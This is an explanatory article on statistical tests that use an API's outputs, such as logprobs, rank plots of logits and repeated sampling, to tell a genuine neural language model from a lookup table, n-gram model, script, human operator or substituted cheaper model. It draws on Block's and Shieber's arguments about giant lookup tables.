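# Does a neural network's output distribution reveal that it is a genuine network rather than a lookup or substitute system?

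## The question, the outputs a tester can see, and the possible substitutes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive a reply. The customer sees only the reply and sometimes a few numbers attached to it. In principle, a table of stored answers, a script or a person could have produced the same text.

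Researchers have built statistical tests that use only the outputs. Some examine the probabilities that a service reports for single words, or the geometry of many such reports. Others count how often sampled answers repeat, or measure the statistics of longer text. The motive is partly commercial. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that customers pay according to the advertised model, and a provider saves money by secretly running something cheaper.

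### From a prompt to a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt "The cat sat on the", the network's layers turn the tokens into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its length, the hidden size (d), is in the thousands for a large model. The last layer holds a vector of the same length for every token in the vocabulary, which often has 100,000 tokens or more. To score a possible next token, such as "mat", the network multiplies that token's vector by the hidden vector entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit.

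As a toy example, let d be 2, let the hidden vector be (1, 2), and let the vocabulary have three tokens: "mat" with the vector (0, 1), "floor" with (1, 0) and "roof" with (2, −1). The logit of "mat" is 0×1 + 1×2 = 2. Similarly, "floor" has a logit of 1 and "roof" has a logit of 0.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Most systems first divide every logit by a number T, the temperature:

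p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "mat" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Logprob at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% | −0.41 |
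| floor | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% | −1.41 |
| roof | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% | −2.41 |

A low temperature T concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. As T approaches zero, that token's probability approaches 1, a setting known as greedy decoding. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so softmax on its own never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

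The last column holds the logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. Neighbouring logprobs in the table differ by exactly 1, and so do the logits. These differences always match at T = 1, because a logprob is the logit minus a constant that all tokens share. A tester who can read every logprob therefore knows every logit up to that constant, which makes logprobs far more informative than text.

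Finally, the system draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. Many services trim the list before the draw. A common setting, top_p, keeps the most probable tokens, just enough to reach a chosen total probability, and discards the rest. With top_p at 0.9 in the example, "mat" and "floor" together reach 91%, so "roof" can never appear even though the network gave it 9%.

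### One token, or a whole answer

The three probabilities in the table form a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every possible next token after a given prompt. A response distribution gives the probabilities of whole answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

The probability of an exact answer shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 successive tokens a probability of 90%, it produces that exact 50-token answer only about once in 200 attempts. There are far too many possible answers for any service to list all their probabilities, so a tester learns about the response distribution by sending the same prompt repeatedly and looking at the responses.

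Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, which complicates the test. In *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude models through software written for OpenAI's API, Anthropic explains that Claude 5 models do this by default and that replies sent this way omit the reasoning. Two identical requests can therefore produce different hidden reasoning, and so different next-token distributions for the first visible word. The tester samples from an average of these softmax distributions over all the possible reasoning, and that average need not have the shape of any one of them.

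### Three levels of access

At most, a tester can see a logprob for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware gets this, and can use that copy to produce a reference sample, meaning outputs known to come from the model in question. Commercial services hardly ever offer full logprobs. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven providers in March 2025 and found none that returned logprobs for more than the top 20 tokens.

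At the middle level, a tester sees the logprob of the token the system chose and the logprobs of its most likely alternatives. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gave a maximum of five alternatives per position. By the 2025 survey, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned 20, three other services returned five, and two returned only the logprob of the chosen token. The remaining four, including Anthropic, returned no logprobs, so a tester saw only text, which is the lowest level.

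Since then the best commercial models have moved towards returning only text. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, supports neither logprobs nor custom values of temperature and top_p. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers using the wider GPT-6 family must remove all of these parameters unless "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that a tester can still get the top few logprobs from those three with reasoning switched off.

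I would not lean on that implication without trying it, and the record of earlier models is a reason for caution.

 

Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that GPT-5.1 returned five alternative tokens per position with reasoning off, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error for requests of two or more. A later poster got 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

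Google announced logprobs for its Gemini models on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but within about a year newer models no longer returned them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that the Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended. Logprobs still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but since September 18, 2026 Google has limited the 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. The forum reply does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in October.

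Anthropic's compatibility interface ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that field empty. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward also reject any temperature below 1 and any top_p other than 0.99, so a tester can sample only at one fixed setting, which excludes the least likely tokens. Anthropic also mentions a text watermark, a hidden signal in the wording. Watermarks commonly steer the random choice of tokens, and if this one does, the text is not quite a plain draw from the softmax.

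A tester who sees only text can estimate the probabilities behind it, but this takes many samples. Pinning down the 66.5% for "mat" to within about one percentage point takes roughly 2,200 samples of the same prompt. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 turns up on average once in 10,000 samples, whereas a full list of logprobs gives its value in a single request. However, the provider supplies those logprobs, and a substitute that can return text can also return made-up numbers.

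### What else could be answering

The simplest substitute is a lookup table, which returns something stored in advance for each input. It may store finished answers, or it may store a probability vector for each prompt and draw from it at random, so that its replies vary as a network's do. Cai and colleagues describe a partial version, in which a provider recognises an auditor's standard prompts and returns saved replies from the genuine model, with saved logprobs if necessary. Prompt caching, a common feature of commercial APIs, differs from a lookup table because it saves work only on the instructions and context that many requests share, and the model still generates each answer.

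An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens in a body of text. If "on the" occurs 1,000 times in that text and "mat" comes next 665 times, the model gives "mat" a probability of 66.5%, the same as the toy network. The model's outputs are real probabilities and sum to one. The two systems calculate their probabilities differently, but a tester can't tell from a single probability which system produced it.

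Scripts are rules written by hand, often combined with retrieval, which means fetching passages from a document store. In *The API Is a Two-Way Mirror*, the pseudonymous blogger obsecurus thinks fraud with a pure rules engine is unlikely, because the engine would break down on unusual requests and any competent buyer would notice. The blogger considers it more plausible that a small model would word the replies while scripts and retrieval determined most of their content.

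People can also substitute for software. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The indictment alleges that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that Nate's AI completed online purchases by itself. According to the indictment, the actual automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in a call centre in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Tests of word probabilities would not have worked on Nate, because it sold completed purchases rather than text.

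The last substitute is another neural network. Cai and colleagues list a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy (one that stores its numbers at lower precision to save memory), a model from a different family, and a version with extra training. Providers sometimes make such swaps openly. On October 8, 2026, Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash and began automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI sells access to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses under the name "chat-latest", so the model behind that name can change.

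### Type, identity and the logic of a test

A program that still requests Gemini 3.7 Flash gets a different neural network from the one it names. A type test checks whether a system belongs to a class, such as neural language models, while an identity test checks whether it is one particular model. Gemini 3.8 Flash should pass any sound type test but fail a good enough identity test for 3.7. Capability does not establish identity either, since, as obsecurus notes, a system can do well on every request a buyer tries without being the model the buyer paid for.

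Both kinds of test use the same statistical vocabulary. The tester starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may contradict. Suppose the claim is that the toy network is answering, so "mat" should complete the sentence 66.5% of the time. The tester asks 100 times and decides in advance to reject the claim if "mat" comes up 58 times or fewer. The genuine network falls that low by chance in just under 5% of such trials, which are false positives. A substitute that answers "mat" only half the time falls to 58 or below in about 96% of trials. This figure is the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference that exists. With 20 questions instead of 100, and a cutoff of 9 that again keeps false positives under 5%, the power drops to 41%. A substitute that also answers "mat" 66.5% of the time can't be detected at any sample size unless the tester tries other prompts.

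Failing to reject the null hypothesis is therefore weak evidence for it when power is low. Cai and colleagues measured the power of a test that compares text samples from two systems. On smaller models, with the false positive rate set at 5%, the test's power to tell a quantized copy from the original stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which means it usually flagged the copy about as often as it would flag the original.

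The two questions have different null hypotheses. In an identity test, the null hypothesis is that the outputs come from the claimed model's distribution, and the tester usually needs a reference sample to estimate it. Even an honest provider may not match that distribution exactly. Cai and colleagues ran two open models with greedy decoding on their own machines and compared the outputs with those of commercial services. The outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts, probably because of differences in hardware and software. In a type test, the null hypothesis covers every network in the class, including ones that nobody outside a company has seen, so there is no single distribution to compare against. The tester has to find a property that all of these networks share and the substitutes lack.

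## Whether a large enough lookup table could pass any test

A lookup table can share any property of a network's outputs if it stores the right outputs. Philosophers studied this problem in connection with the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a designer could, in principle, give a machine a response of the designer's choosing to every possible input. The machine would pass the test, but hardly anyone would say that it was thinking.

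### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), worked the idea out in full. His argument has five steps.

1. A typist can produce only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour.
2. A very large team could therefore, in principle, go through all of them and keep those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. Block suggests that the team write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give.
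3. A simple machine can use the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the judge's next sentence it matches the first three and types the fourth, and so on.
4. The machine would reply sensibly to anything a judge could type within the hour, including everything the judge never gets round to typing.
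5. Its processing is too simple to count as intelligent. Block puts it on a level with a toaster.

Block concludes that even an unlimited capacity for sensible replies does not guarantee intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces them. Philosophers still dispute the fifth step. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a creature run by a lookup table at least processes information, so it might have some level of intelligence.

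The first four steps also work against a tester who only wants to know what type of system is answering, if the table stores a particular network's outputs instead of sensible replies. The vocabulary is finite and services limit the length of a prompt, so there are finitely many prompts. If the table stores the network's next-token distribution for each prompt, it gives every reply with the same probability as the network. A test that wrongly flags the genuine network 5% of the time will therefore flag this table 5% of the time too, whatever it measures and however many samples it takes. Pruss (2024) makes a similar argument about a typical human, Alice, and every finite run of questions and answers she could face. He considers it a good a priori argument that some machine can pass the Turing test.

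Block distinguishes his machine from a two-way radio. A radio also gives sensible replies, but they come from a person who hears the questions, whereas the people who filled the table never hear them. A lookup table differs in the same way from a service that secretly forwards its customers' prompts to another company's model, because there a working network receives and answers each new prompt.

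Block also answers several objections. To the objection that a table can't discuss this morning's news, he replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. To the objection that a table works only up to a fixed length of conversation, he replies that people also have a limit, because they die. (This reply is easier to make for language models, since each has a maximum prompt length.) Another objection is that the table would be too large. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 strings. A tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say is smaller, because only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but it still has about 10^750 branches. Block replies that a claim about the concept of intelligence fails if the machine is merely logically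 possible. Size matters a great deal to a tester, however, who is concerned only with what a real provider could be running.

### Random questions and general capacity

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber grants that Block's machine is logically possible. He argues that a judge can still rule it out by accepting a tiny chance of error and assuming that the machine fits inside the universe.

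The statistical half of this argument starts from a dartboard. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random land in a red patch, the patch very probably covers more than half of the board, including places where no dart landed. Shieber treats questions as darts. He credits a system with a general capacity if it would answer more than half of all possible questions acceptably, and he passes it if it answers at least three-quarters of k randomly chosen questions. A false positive here is a system that passes without having the capacity, not a genuine network that fails. A standard result about random samples, the Chernoff bound, limits its probability:

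P(false positive) < e^(−k/16)

The 16 comes from squaring the gap between the two thresholds: (3/4 − 1/2)² = 1/16. The general formula divides this by twice the share of questions that a borderline system gets wrong. That share is 1/2 here, so the divisor is 1.

| Questions (k) | Bound from the formula | Figure Shieber prints |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 518 | about 1 in 500 |
| 300 | 1 in 140 million | about 1 in 10 billion |
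| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^27 | about 1 in 10^27 |

The middle figure is a mistake, since the formula reaches 1 in 10 billion only at 369 questions. Shieber remarks that at k = 300 one could test a population the size of humanity and expect no false positives, but his bound alone would allow nearly 60 among eight billion. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the bound is loose. A system that can answer exactly half of all questions has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of getting at least 75 out of 100 right, and less than a 1 in 10^17 chance of getting at least 225 out of 300.

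All this holds only if the tester draws the questions uniformly and independently from the whole range of possible ones. A published benchmark doesn't meet this condition, and a provider could have saved its answers. The tester also has to keep the questions secret until sending them. Shieber notes that a transcript of a successful test proves little to anyone else, because an outside reader can't tell whether the system's makers knew the questions in advance. Random questions also can't rule out a relay. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once and passes both by sending each judge's messages to the other.

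Random questions are effective against a lookup table, though. The space needed to store answers to k known questions is proportional to k. Answering half of all possible questions takes space proportional to their number, which grows exponentially with their length. Block considered requiring an intelligent system to avoid such exponential growth, but replied that this is a condition on the system's internal workings, so adopting it would concede his point. Shieber answers that behaviour can reveal whether a system meets the condition. If the questions are long enough, no storage that could exist would hold answers to half of them.

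### The longest test a table could pass

The number of possible questions depends on how predictable the judge's words are. Shieber takes English to carry about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, so guessing the next word is on average like guessing five coin tosses. At 200 words a minute, speech carries 5 × 200 / 60 = 16.7 bits per second, so in t seconds a judge can say roughly 2^(16.7t) different things. The table needs at least one bit for each, which is a low estimate because a real reply takes many bits.

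For the storage, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, allows one bit per Planck volume, a cube whose sides are 1.6 × 10^−35 metres long. Trying to store information more finely than that would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. He begins with a sphere whose radius is 6.9 billion light years, half the distance that light travels in the age of the universe. It holds about 2.8 × 10^182 bits, so the longest test is

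t = log₂(2.8 × 10^182) / 16.7 = 606 / 16.7 ≈ 36 seconds

A machine of that size could not reply in time, because signals from its outer parts would take billions of years to arrive. In a 36-second test, the machine can use only storage within 36 light-seconds of the judge. A sphere of that radius holds about 1.3 × 10^135 bits, which reduces the longest test it could pass to 27 seconds, so storage beyond 27 light-seconds is useless too. Repeating the calculation with the smaller radius changes the limit very little. The final machine has a radius of about 8 million kilometres, holds about 5 × 10^134 bits and can pass a test of up to 27 seconds. Shieber's result is 27.1 seconds. His supplement uses 1.616 × 10^35 Planck lengths to the metre instead of the correct 6.19 × 10^34, and correcting this lowers his result by a quarter of a second.

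The length of the test, t, depends on the logarithm of the storage, so the exact size of the machine has little effect on it. Shieber calculates that a table the size of the Earth would last 25 seconds, and one with a radius of a mile would last 23 seconds. Using a tighter physical limit, which restricts the information in a region according to its surface area, he gets 18 seconds for the largest useful machine. In 2007 he calculated that even a universe with 10^1200 bits of storage would extend the test to only about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

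Assuming an ordinary storage density makes more difference. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, the mile-radius table lasts 5.6 seconds. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds", which fits this table better than the 27-second one.

### Random tokens in place of speech

A tester with an API can send random tokens instead of English. If a program draws each token of the prompt uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, every token carries log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits. Shieber allows almost exactly the same amount for a second of speech, so his limit of 27 seconds becomes about 27 tokens. There are 100,000^27 = 10^135 prompts of that length, roughly twice the number of bits in the 8-million-kilometre machine.

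| Storage | Bits | Random tokens needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| As much as a network of 100 billion 16-bit numbers | 1.6 × 10^12 | 3 |
| Sphere of one-mile radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 1.7 × 10^28 | 6 |
| Sphere the size of the Earth, same density | 1 × 10^39 | 8 |
| Radius of 27 light-seconds, one bit per Planck volume | 5 × 10^134 | 27 |
| Radius of 6.9 billion light years, one bit per Planck volume | 2.8 × 10^182 | 37 |

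The first row is the one to compare with real systems. A network of that size accepts prompts thousands of tokens long, while a table with the same storage couldn't cover every three-token prompt, even at one bit per prompt. If the table stores full next-token distributions at 16 bits per probability, each entry takes 1.6 million bits, and the 27-light-second machine fails at 26 tokens instead of 27.

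A lookup table could cover almost none of the possible prompts once they are slightly longer. There are 10^250 possible prompts of 50 tokens, and the 27-light-second machine could store answers to fewer than one in 10^115 of them, so a single random prompt would almost certainly expose it. Even an impossibly large table that covered half of all prompts would pass a test of 20 random ones only about once in a million attempts.

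A test with random prompts can rule out a lookup table only if the right output depends on the whole prompt. A chat model may well answer most strings of random tokens by saying that the message looks garbled, and a provider needs to store that reply only once. This is less of a problem when a service reports logprobs, since changing any token of the prompt normally shifts them a little. A tester who sees only text needs a random task with an answer that can be checked.

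*Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, responds to John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a manual. The paper replaces it with a simpler room whose behaviour is easier to analyse. According to 3:AM Magazine, Levesque's example is a book for adding twenty 10-digit numbers. Each number has 10^10 possibilities, so the book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries (the magazine misprints this as 10×200). That is more than the number of bits in the largest sphere above, yet a tester can generate such a sum and check the answer in an instant.

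### What counts as a table

A program of a few lines can also add twenty numbers, and it needs almost no storage. So the argument from size works only against an actual table, and people who discuss Block's machine often turn it into something else. Block himself replied to the objection about size by suggesting a hybrid with fewer stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" borrowed from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords.

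*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) sets three ground rules for the debate. The first forbids the program from saving part of the conversation in a labelled storage location and inserting it into a later reply, because the program would then no longer just be looking things up. If the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, a true table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. It would also have to store its pauses, since a program imitating a person would reveal itself by instantly dividing 40,803 by 203.

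McDermott doubts that a few tricks would shrink the table noticeably. He limits the judge to messages of at most 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and still counts about 10^367 possible messages. Fifty exchanges then give (10^367)^50 = 10^18350 branches, although his preprint gives 10^17500 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 10^22278 from the published version. He thinks that writing a program that needed only a tiny fraction of this would require solving serious research problems in AI.

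His second rule is that nobody may fill the table by having people act out all the conversations, because the judge would then be talking to those people after a delay. This rule matters for deciding whether the table has a mind, but it matters less to someone testing for a lookup table, because a stored answer is a lookup even if a genuine network produced it.

The third rule allows for a computer program that models human thought, apart from conscious experience. McDermott then shows how such a program could become a table without anyone writing the replies. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, often speed up a loop by writing out several copies of its body, which is called unrolling. If a program runs for only an hour, a compiler could in principle unroll it completely and give each possible input its own branch, which would produce Block's table. None of the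 steps changes the program's replies, and McDermott sees no step at which its intelligence, if it had any, would disappear.

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length could also be converted into a lookup table. The mapping from prompts to outputs would stay the same, so it can't distinguish the network from the table. The difference is that the table stores a separate entry for every prompt it can answer, while the network computes all its answers from one fixed set of stored numbers.

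If a system keeps giving correct outputs to fresh, sufficiently long random prompts, a tester can conclude that it is not relying on exhaustive storage, because no machine that could exist has room for the table. But it may still be a compact program other than a neural network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about intelligence, that other ways of merely simulating a thinker may remain even if physics rules out the giant table. Levesque's sums rule out a book of stored answers but not a few lines of code that add the numbers. An n-gram model is not a neural network either, but it also gives a probability for the next token after any random prompt.

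## The shape of a single next-token distribution

A tester has to look at the probabilities themselves to tell an n-gram model from a network. One approach examines only how fast the probabilities fall from the most likely token to the tenth and the thousandth, regardless of which tokens they belong to.

### The rank plot

To draw a rank plot, the tester sorts the logits from highest to lowest and plots each one against the natural logarithm of its rank. Logprobs at T = 1 give the same plot shifted up or down.

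In October 2026, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, examined ten open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They took the first 20,000 tokens of each of ten Project Gutenberg books and had every model predict each next token from the 128 before it. In each distribution, the top 2,000 logits lay close to a straight line:

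z(r) ≈ μ − α ln r

Here z(r) is the logit at rank r, μ is the height of the line at rank 1, and α is the slope, or how steeply the logits fall. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, averaged about 0.99 for every model. The average slope ranged from 1.41 for a mid-sized GPT-2 to 1.70 for the larger Pythia model.

A power law for the probabilities follows directly. Softmax exponentiates each logit, and exp(μ − α ln r) equals e^μ × r^(−α). The factor e^μ appears in every term of the sum that softmax divides by, so it cancels:

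p(r) ≈ r^(−α) / Σₛ s^(−α)

The sum runs over all ranks s. With a slope of 1.6 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula gives the top token a probability of 44%, the second 14%, the tenth 1.1% and the hundredth 0.03%.

Engineers had relied on this power law before anyone examined it closely. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) described a way of choosing tokens that keeps the text at a chosen level of predictability. Before choosing each token, the method assumes the next-token distribution follows a power law and estimates the exponent from about 100 of the most likely tokens. The estimate uses only the ratios between neighbouring probabilities, so the sum in the formula drops out and a partial list is enough. Mirostat's success is weak evidence for the power law, because Basu and colleagues also built a version that doesn't assume it and controlled predictability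 almost as well.

### Where the line fits badly

In *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, Hu and Tang (2026) found a similar law but a looser fit. They needed to know the typical shape of Llama 3.1's predictions to compress text with it, so they fitted lines to more than 100,000 distributions from Wikipedia articles, using the top 12,825 tokens of each. The slopes clustered around 1.8, with an average R² of 0.923.

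Hu and Tang also found that the top five or so tokens often don't follow the law, with a large drop in probability between them and the rest. Beyond rank 100,000, the probabilities fall towards zero much faster than the law predicts. A fit can have a high R² even if it misses the top tokens, because half of the points in a fit to 2,000 tokens come from ranks 1,001 to 2,000. At a slope of 1.6, those thousand tokens together hold only 0.4% of the probability.

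This makes commercial services harder to test, since even the less restrictive ones in the 2025 survey returned only the top 20 logprobs. A quarter of those fall in the region where the law is least reliable, as do almost all the logprobs from a service that returns only five alternatives. Narashiman and colleagues found that the fit worsens as the list gets shorter. For the four models they checked this way, the average R² was between 0.96 and 0.97 over the top 100 tokens.

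The slope also depends on how many of the top tokens are included. The two trained Pythia models had slopes of 1.57 and 1.62 over the top 500 tokens, compared with 1.65 and 1.70 over the top 2,000. The slope varies with the text too, and tends to be steeper where the model is more certain of the next token. Across books, a model's average slope had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.27, almost as large as the whole range between the ten models. A tester would therefore have to compare systems using the same prompts and the same number of top tokens.

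### Random noise also gives a straight line

A good fit would be useful evidence of a trained network if nothing else produced one. To check, Narashiman and colleagues generated random numbers, sorted them and fitted the same line to them.

| Source of the values | R² | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.75 | 0.001 to 0.020 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.99 | about 0.3 |
| Lognormal noise | 0.92 | 4.67 to 10.6 |
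| Pythia models before training (top 500) | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Pythia models after training (top 500) | 0.99 | 1.57 and 1.62 |
| All ten trained models (top 2,000) | 0.99 | 1.41 to 1.70 |

Sorted Gaussian noise fits the line about as well as a language model does, so a good fit is no evidence of what produced the numbers. Only the slope separates the trained models from the noise in the table. The slope also separates trained models from untrained ones, even though both are neural networks. In the Pythia models, the slope rose during training, and the fit temporarily worsened. After 64 of the 143,000 training steps, R² had dropped to 0.68 in the smaller model and 0.81 in the larger. By step 512, R² was back to 0.99, and the slopes had reached 1.13 and 1.16.

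Exponential noise, another of the study's controls, had an R² of 0.97, and simple algebra explains why it makes a line. If the noise has mean b, the share of values above x is e^(−x/b). Among V values, about V × e^(−x/b) are therefore larger than x. The value at rank r is the one for which this number equals r, and solving for x gives

x = b ln V − b ln r

This is the logit law with slope b, so exponential noise with a mean of 1.6 has a slope of about 1.6, in the middle of the range for trained models.

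The slope may also reflect language more than networks. Training rewards a network for matching how often each token follows a given context. If the match were perfect, every logit would equal the logarithm of the true probability plus a constant, and the rank plot would show the distribution of the language itself. Narashiman and colleagues point this out, but add that a real network isn't guaranteed to match perfectly, and they leave open why the slopes fall in such a narrow range. An n-gram model estimates the same probabilities by counting, so if the slope comes from the language, a good enough n-gram model should have a similar one.

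### How to get any slope

A provider can imitate the slope without exponential noise by rescaling the values it uses. Multiplying them by five multiplies the slope by five and leaves R² unchanged, so the Gaussian noise in the table would go from a slope of 0.3 to 1.5.

Temperature does the same thing, since softmax divides every logit by T:

z(r) / T ≈ μ / T − (α / T) ln r

Applying a temperature T changes the slope from α to α / T. A model with a slope of 1.6 at T = 1 has a slope of 3.2 at T = 0.5 and 0.8 at T = 2. An untrained network with a slope of 0.2 at T = 1 reaches 1.6 at T = 0.125. If a service reports logprobs after applying a temperature that the tester doesn't know, the measured slope could have almost any value.

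Temperature doesn't change the ratio of two distances on the plot, because it rescales both equally. In *Top-nσ*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how many standard deviations the highest logit lies above the mean. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, most logits formed a bell curve, but the highest was about 10 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 128,000 Gaussian values, roughly the size of that model's vocabulary, is typically only 4.4 standard deviations above the mean at any temperature. But exponential noise reaches about 11, so a substitute that used it would pass this test. Computing the ratio also requires the full list of logprobs.

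Researchers don't agree on which distribution the logits follow. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025) found that a Student t distribution fits GPT-2's logits better than a Gaussian. The Student t is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values much more often. The evidence is thin because the paper shows the fit for only one random prompt.

The choice of distribution affects the top of the rank plot. Sorted Gaussian values flatten out towards rank 1, exponential values stay on a straight line, and Student t values get steeper. The large drop after the first few tokens that Hu and Tang describe looks more like a Student t than a Gaussian. On Llama 3.2 1B, Narashiman and colleagues found that a curve with one extra parameter fitted slightly better than the straight line (R² of 0.996 versus 0.992). They chose the line because it is simpler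 and don't claim it is uniquely correct. Whichever distribution is right, a program can draw random numbers from it, so matching the shape doesn't require a network.

### A context seen seven times

An n-gram model's distribution also shows signs of counting that are unrelated to its slope. Suppose the model's text contains "landed on the" seven times, followed by "mat" four times, "floor" twice and "roof" once. The simplest model divides each count by seven. A common fix, add-one smoothing, adds one to every token's count. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the probability becomes (count + 1) / (7 + 100,000).

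Another repair, interpolation, mixes the fractions with each token's overall frequency in the text. In the last column of the table, the fractions have a weight of 0.9 and the overall frequencies have a weight of 0.1. The assumed overall frequencies are 5% for "the" and 30, 100, 50 and 20 per million tokens for "mat", "floor", "roof" and "sofa".

| Next token | Count | Unsmoothed | Add-one | Interpolated |
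|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 4/7 = 57.1% | 0.0050% | 51.4% |
| floor | 2 | 2/7 = 28.6% | 0.0030% | 25.7% |
| roof | 1 | 1/7 = 14.3% | 0.0020% | 12.9% |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.0010% | 0.5% |
| sofa | 0 | 0 | 0.0010% | 0.0002% |

The unsmoothed column shows signs of having been computed from counts. Every probability is a fraction with a small denominator, and 99,997 tokens are tied at exactly zero.

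The three positive probabilities are not suspicious on a rank plot, where they have a slope of 1.23 and an R² of 0.98. The toy network with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has the same R² and a slope of 1.78. At a temperature of about 1.44, its softmax gives exactly 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, because each count is half the one before and the logits are evenly spaced.

Larger networks can also imitate counts. Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that transformers, the usual design for language models, can reproduce any n-gram model exactly if they use hard or sparse attention. Attention is the step that combines information from earlier tokens. Hard and sparse attention can ignore some tokens completely, whereas ordinary softmax attention gives every token it can see at least a little weight.

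### How reliable the signs of counting are

Small denominators are evidence of counting only when the context is rare. About 3,000 different fractions between 0 and 1 have denominators of 100 or less. If a service reports probabilities to six decimal places, an arbitrary probability matches one of these fractions by chance about 0.3% of the time, so several tokens whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/7 would be strong evidence of counting. But if a context occurs 1,000 times, every possible probability lies within 0.05 percentage points of some multiple of 1/1,000, so a match at that precision isn't evidence of counting. A tester who sees only text has a much harder task, because estimating the probability of "mat" to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 245,000 samples.

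Zero probabilities are easier to see, and modern count-based models can produce many of them. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in its text collection and counts which tokens followed it. The collection reached 5 trillion tokens. In a test with 360 billion of them, the model gave one token a probability of 1 and every other token zero at more than half of the positions in human-written text. That token was correct about 75% of the time.

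A network can also appear to give some tokens zero probability. Top_p trimming can keep a token out of the text even when the network gave it a positive probability. Rounding can turn a probability very close to 1 into exactly 1, which leaves zero for every other token. The tester needs zero probabilities in logprobs that the service calculated before any trimming, at a precision that could have shown a small positive probability.

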